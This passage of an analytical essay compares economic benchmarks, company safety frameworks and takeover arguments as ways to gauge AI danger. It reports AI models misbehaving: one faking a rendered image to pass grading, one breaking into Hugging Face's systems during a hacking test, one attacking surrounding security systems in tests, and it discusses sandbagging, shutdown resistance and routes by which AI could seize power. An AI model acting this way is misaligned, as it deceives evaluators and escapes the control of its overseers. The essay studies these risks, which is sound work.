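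Robots are also expensive. They compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks, and Anthropic calculates that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if prices keep falling at their past rate. It could take less time if AI speeds up the design of robots or makes cheap ones more useful. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated test of controlling two robot arms, against 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This does not make the hardware cheaper, but it suggests that general-purpose models are getting better at controlling robots.

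Much office work is missing too. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people, extensive unwritten know-how or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management because they require clients or colleagues. A score can therefore cover a sales manager's slides without covering her negotiations.

Unpaid care is absent for the more basic reason that GDP does not count it. A method that ranks occupations by total pay gives no weight to a parent's care for a child or a daughter's care for her father. Someone who cites these benchmarks to claim that AI will soon do "most work" has left out a large part of what people do for one another.

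No official list of occupations includes organising a coup, defrauding pensioners or building an illegal weapon. Some of the skills needed for these crimes appear under lawful jobs. O*NET, for instance, covers penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In GDPval's data they fall under "Computer Occupations, All Other", and Patwardhan and colleagues dropped all such catch-all categories. The job closest to criminal hacking therefore could not be selected, however well it pays.

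### Narrow products and “Replacement AI”

Hendrycks and colleagues object to equating AGI with economic value because narrow technologies can be worth a great deal. The iPhone, for example, has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They make this point alongside a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI capable of earning $100 billion in profit.

The objection is decisive against a profit threshold, because a successful phone could pass it. It is weaker against a list of occupations, because no phone can draft a contract, design a machine part and plan a hospital's budget. A modified version still applies to such a list, because a developer could train a separate narrow system for each of GDPval's 44 occupations. Together the systems might score well even if none of them could learn an occupation outside the list.

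Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial answer. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do the jobs they took next. An AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting", they argue, would probably have general cognitive skills and could take on new jobs as they arose. To show that a system meets the "without overfitting" condition, evaluators would have to test it on kinds of work that its developers had not prepared it for.

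Hendrycks and colleagues define the economic milestone separately from AGI. They call it "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks more effectively and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Unlike their definition of AGI, it includes physical tasks. Because it also requires AI to cost less than people, a fall in the price of robots could bring the milestone closer without any gain in intelligence.

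Replacement AI is the better milestone for claims that people will lose their economic bargaining power. As long as employers need drivers, nurses and electricians, those workers can still strike. AI that could do only office work would take this leverage from office workers first.

### Dangerous systems that fail at jobs, and the reverse

A low score on a list of jobs, like a low AGI score, provides little evidence about misuse. The best system's score of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 was good evidence against imminent mass unemployment among freelancers, but no evidence about cyberattacks or pathogens.

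A high score can mislead in the other direction. Arguments that AI could seize power usually assume that a system can pursue a plan for months without instructions, acquire resources, hide its aims and resist being shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues put some of these abilities in a separate category, "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Neither benchmark tests for these skills, since each gives the system a complete brief and grades a single set of files. GPT-5's performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, so that it had to work out more of the context. Brand and Burnham expect that even systems with very high scores would mostly shift people towards planning, delegating and checking, and would not automate whole professions.

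This gap comes partly from the samples. A system that did most paid work from start to finish, including managing people and negotiating deals, would have many of the skills that takeover arguments depend on. But OpenAI's charter requires only "most" work, and the rest could include the jobs that involve strategy and command. By contrast, fears about unemployment or about an owner who no longer needs employees do not require the AI to have ambitions of its own.

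Averages also hide rare, serious failures. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5's results on tasks where it had lost to the human. The experts judged about 3 percent of these results catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The win rate counts such a result the same as a badly formatted slide.

The two benchmarks also gave different results on long tasks, which matter for predictions that AI will soon work unsupervised for weeks. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that take human experts longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Models quickly finished some projects that take people many hours, such as digital art, but failed at some short ones, such as transcribing music. Whether longer work is harder for AI therefore depends on the work sampled.

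### Whether paid work is harder to game than exams

Companies can train a model for an exam without making it much more useful. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the ceiling on leading benchmarks within two years. Defenders of economic tests can argue that commissioned work has no answer key to memorise, and that a system has done the job if it produces something a client would buy. The Remote Labor Index also keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers cannot train on them.

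The evidence supports only part of this reply. GDPval's 220 graded tasks are public, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of them assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier now that accounts of that period are on the web.

Appearance may also sway the judges. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first GDPval results largely because of its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The news site The Decoder suggests that neat formatting can win points even when the content is no better. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for visual errors, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Rewarding appearance may be fair, since clients pay for tidy slides, but it makes the score a poorer guide to how well a system reasons.

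When asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, when human judges had accepted 6.25 percent. This overestimate is a reason for caution about GDPval-AA, which also used an AI judge when Brand and Burnham reviewed it.

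Economic tests are harder to game than exams mainly when skilled people inspect the results closely, which is expensive. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, human judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each automation decision, for projects that had taken professionals an average of 29 hours. The judges agreed 94 percent of the time, but nearly all the AI work was bad enough to reject. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

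## The view that only dangerous capabilities should be listed

Some people would assess catastrophic risk using only the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as the ability to help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. They would set general lists aside because neither a profile of mental abilities nor a win rate on office work shows whether an AI system has these capabilities. Several leading AI companies take this approach in their safety frameworks, published policies that name dangerous capabilities and commit the company to safeguards once a model has them.

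### One capability may be enough

Definitions of AGI usually require a system to do well in most or all of the domains on their list, but high ability in one domain may be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose a system scores 10 out of 100 in nine domains and 95 in the design of pathogens. Its average is 18.5 and its lowest score is 10, so it fails any sensible test of generality. Under a list of dangerous capabilities, one score above the threshold is enough for the system to count as dangerous, so this one does.

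A malicious user can also make up for much of what the system lacks. If he already has a motive, money and a laboratory, the system only has to supply the knowledge he is missing.

Hendrycks and colleagues follow this reasoning in their definitions of pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI. Neither definition requires a good score on long-term memory, hearing or any other ability in their AGI test. They write that such systems can arrive before or after AGI. That uncertainty is enough to support the argument, because it makes waiting for AGI before taking precautions risky.

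OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a partial example of danger arriving before generality. In September 2026 OpenAI gave it the company's highest danger rating for cybersecurity, although it completed only 20.8 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard. The example is only partial because OpenAI released Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A better example is the model OpenAI released in February 2026, the first it treated as reaching the lower of its two danger levels for cybersecurity.

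A list of harms is also more useful to developers building safeguards. If a model can help make biological weapons, its developer needs to stop users from extracting that help. If it can break into computer networks, the developer also has to worry about what the model might do without a malicious user. A developer who knew only that a model was an AGI would not know which of these precautions to take.

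### How a harm gets onto OpenAI's list

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw partly on an earlier framework from Meta:

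- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario reaches the level of damage above.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
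- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, which keeps the list short. A gradual loss of jobs, for example, could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably fail the last one because governments would have years to respond.

Three categories qualified, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is still in development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

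| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
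| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds flaws and develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention; or devises and carries out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal |
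| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking software through a flaw that its makers do not yet know about.

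The High threshold for biology compares what a novice can do with the model to what the same novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Human experts are not part of the comparison. The fixed date matters because, if each model were compared only with the previous one, novices could become much more capable through many small gains without any single model crossing the threshold.

The baseline date can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The self-improvement threshold uses a 2024 baseline. When the framework appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's models would already have been very close to High with a 2021 baseline.

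To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal group of leaders reviews the results, can request deeper studies such as laboratory experiments or outside evaluations, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

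Below the Tracked Categories are five "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds of their own:

- carrying out long sequences of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests
- surviving, replicating and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats

OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards by propensity as well as ability, so its list covers more than capabilities. These categories can still affect decisions. For instance, if OpenAI finds that a model is sandbagging, it may assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. But a model could become much better at surviving and replicating without automatically triggering any safeguard. Under the framework, OpenAI would respond by moving that category onto the tracked list.

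### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's lists

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. The framework has levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new level for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. It also extended the rules for models that could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree. Before releasing a model that reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a detailed argument that the risks are manageable. For advanced AI research capabilities, it also does this before large-scale internal use.

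In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains to detect less extreme risks sooner. These are lower thresholds within a domain, and are easily confused with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which are whole domains. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed its own lower levels, Low and Medium, because they did not affect its decisions. Mowshowitz regretted the change because those ratings had let outsiders discuss how far a model was from danger. With only two thresholds, a model just short of High looks the same as a harmless one.

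The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. They named cyberattacks as an area to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. A sharp rise in hacking ability would have called for study and perhaps extra precautions under Anthropic's list, whereas it could halt development under OpenAI's.

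The three companies agree on biological and chemical weapons and on AI research, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges taking ideas from Anthropic's and Meta's policies, so if one company overlooks a harm, the others may leave it off their lists as a result. A document's purpose also affects which domains it lists. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to meet new legal requirements, and that framework does cover harmful manipulation and loss of control.

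### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model in all uses where it could act on its own.

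At about the same time, OpenAI was dealing with an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the two developments together led the company to slow down. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

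OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the suspicion. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. But OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts also had the model attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It found a way to run commands on a computer just by getting its browser to open a web file, and a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

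This is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, but it does not show that every part of the threshold was met. The Critical definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems and to exploits "of all severity levels", while OpenAI's published examples concern a few pieces of software. The company had to judge that these examples were representative. Its framework allows this because the final decision is based on all the available evidence, including test scores.

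OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The Critical rating delayed the release but did not prevent it, and it added conditions, including limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

The case for release rested partly on propensity. One test gave models an opportunity to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI used the list of dangerous capabilities to determine when to be concerned, but it needed evidence about the model's behaviour to decide whether those concerns had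 been resolved.

The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on version 2, had observed that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still under way. In September, the company judged Astra by the two conditions in version 2. OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards for a Critical model while preparing that model for release.

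### Threats that nobody can measure yet

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the framework covers only dangers that someone has already imagined and can measure. He thinks a strategy of defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed, particularly when the opponent may be an AI system that can act for itself. The first version, from 2023, treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate risk category. Under version 2, OpenAI would instead revise the framework once somebody had identified the new threat. Mowshowitz also objects to the lower status of autonomous replication, because a benchmark published that same week suggested that models were getting close to it.

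Nuclear weapons show how the measurability criterion can override severity. OpenAI moved them from the tracked list to the research list in 2025. Its reasons included the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and the fact that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That secrecy makes it hard to test whether a model can help build a bomb, but it doesn't change how many people the bomb would kill. Mowshowitz still accepts this particular change because he thinks biological weapons are by far the greater danger.

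A strict rule could exclude a capability with a higher expected death toll than one it includes. Suppose one capability is measurable and has a 1 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, while another cannot be measured and has a 0.1 percent chance of causing 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first and 10,000 for the second, but only the first could qualify for tracking.

The companies argue that a threshold cannot bind anyone unless it can be measured. In the example above, the 0.1 percent would be a guess, and a company under commercial pressure could replace it with a smaller one. In its framework, OpenAI promises "thresholds we can measure" so that it can tell when a model has become dangerous enough to need safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked areas as those with "mature evaluations" and says the company is developing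 tests for the others. On this view, a domain stays on the research list until someone works out how to test for it.

This reply is convincing about what a firm commitment requires. If OpenAI had promised to halt development whenever it could not rule out an unknown danger, it would have had to halt at once, because nobody can rule out unknown dangers. The warning about Astra was informative only because tests of earlier models had given OpenAI less reason for concern.

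But the reply does not justify leaving a domain without any threshold until the tests are mature. The Astra decision depended on expert judgment even in cybersecurity, where good tests exist and success is easy to verify. Experts could make similar judgments about whether a model can survive and copy itself, though with wider margins of error. Another option for a poorly understood domain, based on Google DeepMind's lower levels, is to attach modest duties, such as closer study, to early signs of a capability and more demanding duties to stronger evidence.

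Another weakness of measurable thresholds is that the clearest measurement may come too late. One sign of Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. Mowshowitz calculates that by the time OpenAI could confirm this, at least three more generations, and probably four, would have passed, because each new model would speed up work on the next. The framework treats this sign as a backstop. Another sign, a superhuman research agent, should appear sooner but is harder to define.

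The Hugging Face incident only loosely fits Mowshowitz's objection about unforeseen threats. The model broke in while taking a test of hacking ability, so the domain was already on OpenAI's list, and the 2025 framework had warned that a model with strong cyber skills might escape its restrictions. The failure was in estimating the model's ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

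OpenAI's response went beyond its list of harms. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the model's rating in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It may catch unlisted dangers, but OpenAI first has to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol overall, which requires a broader measure than a list of harms can provide.

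## The view that a few power-granting fields decide the danger

An AI system acting against people on its own, without a criminal to supply money or a laboratory, would have to acquire those resources itself. Several writers who worry about losing control of AI have therefore asked which fields a system must excel in to gain power over people. Their short lists omit most of what people can do. Some think excelling at AI research alone would be enough to begin with, because the system could then build successors that excel in the other fields.

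### The lists side by side

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good, defines such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea later called the singularity. Good's definition covers every intellectual field, but his argument uses only machine design. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would not meet the definition, but it could still start the process.

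Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names six "superpowers" that might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists them as "intelligence amplification" (making itself smarter), "strategizing", "social manipulation", "hacking", "technology research" and "economic productivity". An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. But a system need not begin with all six. According to the guide, one with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills.

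Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar. To have "advanced capabilities", a system must do better than any person at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His introduction gives the examples "scientific research, business/military/political strategy, engineering, and persuasion/manipulation", and his fuller definition adds hacking. Neither version specifies how many of these tasks a system must master, and Carlsmith does not think it has to be an AGI. He also requires the system to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and to understand what it would gain from power over people.

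In 2016, the analyst Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky later described a kind of system that could produce those effects, called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It could take over more or less "all of the human activities needed to speed up" progress in science and technology. PASTA might be a collection of systems, in which some write papers, others look for errors and "manager" AIs allocate the work. Karnofsky thinks something narrower than AGI would be enough to transform the world, but PASTA may not be much narrower, because "all of the human activities" in science include running laboratories and managing people.

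*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI goes from automating programming to controlling the world within a few years, begins with the narrowest list. Two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder:** does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again faster and in many copies.
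- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** is "vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research".
- **Artificial superintelligence:** is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task".

The full definition of a superhuman coder is more demanding than the short one. A company must be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The definition does not require the AI to decide which experiments are worth running.

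Hendrycks and colleagues define a similar milestone, "Recursive AI", which can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and so produce markedly more advanced systems without human input. (OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is similar.) They list Recursive AI separately from AGI and superintelligence, so by their definitions an AI system could automate its own development before it matched an educated adult in every domain.

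| Milestone | Persuasion | Strategy | Hacking | Needs only AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Implied | Implied | Implied | No, but the argument uses only machine design |
| Bostrom's superpowers | Named | Named | Named | Possibly, as a starting point |
| Carlsmith's advanced capabilities | Named | Named | Named in one of two wordings | Unclear, because "some set" of tasks is enough |
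| Karnofsky's PASTA | Not named | Not named | Not named | No, it needs all of science and technology |
| *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder | Not included | Not included | Not included | Yes, and only the coding |
| *AI 2027*'s two AI researcher milestones | Not included | Not included | Not included | Yes |
| *AI 2027*'s artificial superintelligence | Implied | Implied | Implied | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' Recursive AI | Not included | Not included | Not included | Yes |

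Skill in one field can carry over to another. A superhuman coder would probably be a good hacker, even though the definition of a superhuman coder does not mention hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, predicts that AI "will scare people with hacking" before it scares them with bioterrorism, partly because AI is improving so quickly at coding. OpenAI's Astra, which reached the company's highest danger rating in cybersecurity, fits that prediction. Persuasion and political strategy are not as closely linked to programming.

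### From AI research to power over people

Together, the lists suggest an argument in four steps:

1. AI systems become better than people at coding and mathematics.
2. These skills allow them to automate AI research.
3. Automated research produces systems that excel in the fields the earlier ones lacked, such as persuasion, strategy and engineering.
4. Systems with all these abilities can gain power over people.

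The conclusion concerns only what AI systems could do, and an argument for catastrophe needs more than that. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that systems with his three properties would be possible and affordable by 2070, but only about a 5 percent chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. These estimates imply about a one in thirteen chance of catastrophe if such systems can be built. In 2022 he raised the 5 percent estimate to more than 10 percent. The rest of his argument concerns incentives, the systems' objectives and people's ability to correct mistakes.

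The argument depends most on its third step, which gets from a short list of abilities to all the others. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described one way this could happen in a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence. She expects automated research to produce AI that learns new skills from far less data than today's systems need. That AI could then learn to operate robots, mine ore and make computer chips. She argues that once machines ran the whole chain of AI production better without people than with them, they could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

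Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone reached | Speed-up of AI software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of no gap at all |
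| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | |

To get from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, research has to add abilities in the missing fields. The median forecast is that this would take 95 years of work at human speed, which is less than five months at 250 times that speed and about two and a half weeks at 2,000 times. But the 80 percent range runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and a million years of work would take five centuries even at 2,000 times human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced it. Even so, the range shows that people who take this argument seriously can be very unsure whether excellence in AI research would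 lead to excellence at everything.

A field that is missing from the starting list can block the argument at different points:

| Missing field | What its absence would block | What might make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgment | Automating AI research | Human scientists who direct the AI |
| Ability to learn from little data | Automating research, and then acquiring other fields | Large amounts of artificial training data |
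| Persuasion | Gaining power | Money, hacking, or people who hand over control willingly |
| Hacking | Gaining power | Access that people have granted |
| Strategy | Gaining power without alerting people too early | Human allies who can plan |
| Physical skill | Keeping power without human workers | Paid or coerced human labour |

An AI system that was poor at persuasion could still automate AI research. Its weakness would matter only later, if that research had failed to fix it. Research might fail to do so in fields where success is hard to check. Developers can train a system to program by testing whether its code works, but they have little to train it on when the task is to outmanoeuvre a government, because nobody can quickly find out whether a ten-year plan would have worked.

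*AI 2027* does not depend much on persuasion. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that companies and governments in the scenario put AI systems in charge because the systems are so capable and are also "maybe doing a bit of persuasion." Competition adds pressure, since a country that refused to let AI run its industry would fall behind one that allowed it.

An AI could also start from a capability other than AI research. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with superhuman powers of manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it, and that one good at hacking or business could raise the money to pay them. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) describes a route that doesn't require self-improvement. The paper's list of "crucial capabilities" consists mostly of ones that could inflict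 major damage: "social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare". A fairly "dumb" AGI with these might be able to take over without ever becoming superintelligent. Evidence that AI cannot automate research would therefore weaken the four-step argument without ruling out a takeover by another route.

### What AI could do in research by 2026

Good evidence supports the first step. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can often complete very large software engineering tasks when the results are easy to check. Its author had expected AI progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be a good deal faster. In mathematics, AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in 2026, and computers checked every step of the proofs.

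The evidence for the second step is weaker. Cotra separates three stages in the automation of any field. At "adequacy", AI can make at least some progress without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without people. In her 2026 post, she judged that AI research had not even reached adequacy. She thought that if teams of AI agents replaced every human researcher, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wrote that she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

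That judgment is compatible with large contributions from AI. Cotra compares AI to farm machinery. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90 percent without the machines, but by 100 percent without the farmers. A company could likewise get most of its code from AI and still depend completely on its human researchers. Her standard for full automation is that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed.

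A direct measure of how much AI speeds up AI research would help. Sarma and colleagues call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that governments revise any plans based on slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. AI companies are best placed to track this share, but they may be reluctant to disclose it for competitive reasons.

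None of this evidence tests the later steps. Programming and formal mathematics are unusual because a computer can check the answers, so success in them is a poor guide to whether AI research can produce a good negotiator or military strategist.

### Experiments, computing power and judgment

AI research involves much more than writing code. Researchers have to choose an experiment, wait for it to run on expensive chips and work out what the result means. If coding takes up a share c of the time and becomes 100 times faster while everything else stays the same, research as a whole speeds up by

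S = 1 / (1 − c + c/100).

If coding takes up half of research time, research becomes just under twice as fast. For research to become five times as fast, coding would have to take up 81 percent of the time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that such bottlenecks exist. They assume superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but AI progress only 5 times faster. Even the fivefold speedup requires benefits beyond the time saved on coding, such as more freedom to decide which projects get computing power first. They admit they do not know the true figure.

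Judgment is a more serious obstacle than waiting time, because without it AI cannot take over the choice of experiments at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already match or nearly match the best AI researchers, and a 30 percent chance that closing the gap would require a scientific advance and not just more engineering. They note that it is easier to test whether code works than whether a piece of research contributes much to its field. They still expect human researchers to solve such a problem within years, as researchers have solved similar ones over the past decade.

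Limits on experiments and computing power therefore weaken claims about how fast AI will advance more than claims about what it will eventually be able to do. Carlsmith's argument hardly depends on speed, since he puts less emphasis than other writers on sudden leaps in capability. *AI 2027* depends on speed heavily, because its human characters have only months to notice that something is wrong.

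### Whether broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from automating research. They think people overestimate how much research contributes to growth. They also argue that research takes far more than abstract reasoning, including coordinating with colleagues and handling equipment, and that by the time AI could do all of that, it could do many other jobs.

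This argument is strong for chemistry or medicine but weaker for AI research, which people do mostly on computers. If it also holds for AI research, a short list of decisive fields is the wrong thing to watch, and watching a list of jobs would give earlier warning.

Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI would not need superpowers to overpower humanity. He imagines a system that can do everything a remote worker can do and nothing more. Using published estimates of how much computing power such systems need, he calculates that the computing power used to train the system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If the copies coordinated against people, their numbers would make up for their ordinary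 abilities. This route to danger requires a system to meet a modest standard in many domains rather than be superhuman in one.

### Ability and power

The last step assumes that ability brings power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that ability always brings power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent computer and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty for his own side, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

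Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, though their brains are much the same, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. On this view, an AI system's power depends largely on what people let it control, which companies, courts and regulators can limit. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a related limit in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Systems such as self-driving cars have to learn from mistakes they make in the real world. This takes time, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

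Institutions can slow AI down, but they can also give it power. In *AI 2027*, AI systems gain most of their influence through official decisions, and by the end the people who formally approve the systems' actions have little real say. The dispute is therefore partly about whether institutions would keep restraining AI when a rival company or country was moving faster, which no test of AI abilities such as coding or persuasion can settle.

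AI's physical dependence on people may be a firmer limit. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could sustain itself and grow if every human died. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Their debate is partly about the shortcomings of robots and practical know-how that nobody has written down. In Lifland's account of *AI 2027*, the AI systems kill almost everyone only once they are self-sufficient. If Lee is right, an AI system that seized power would still need people to run its power stations and chip factories.

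## The view that no list of domains is neutral

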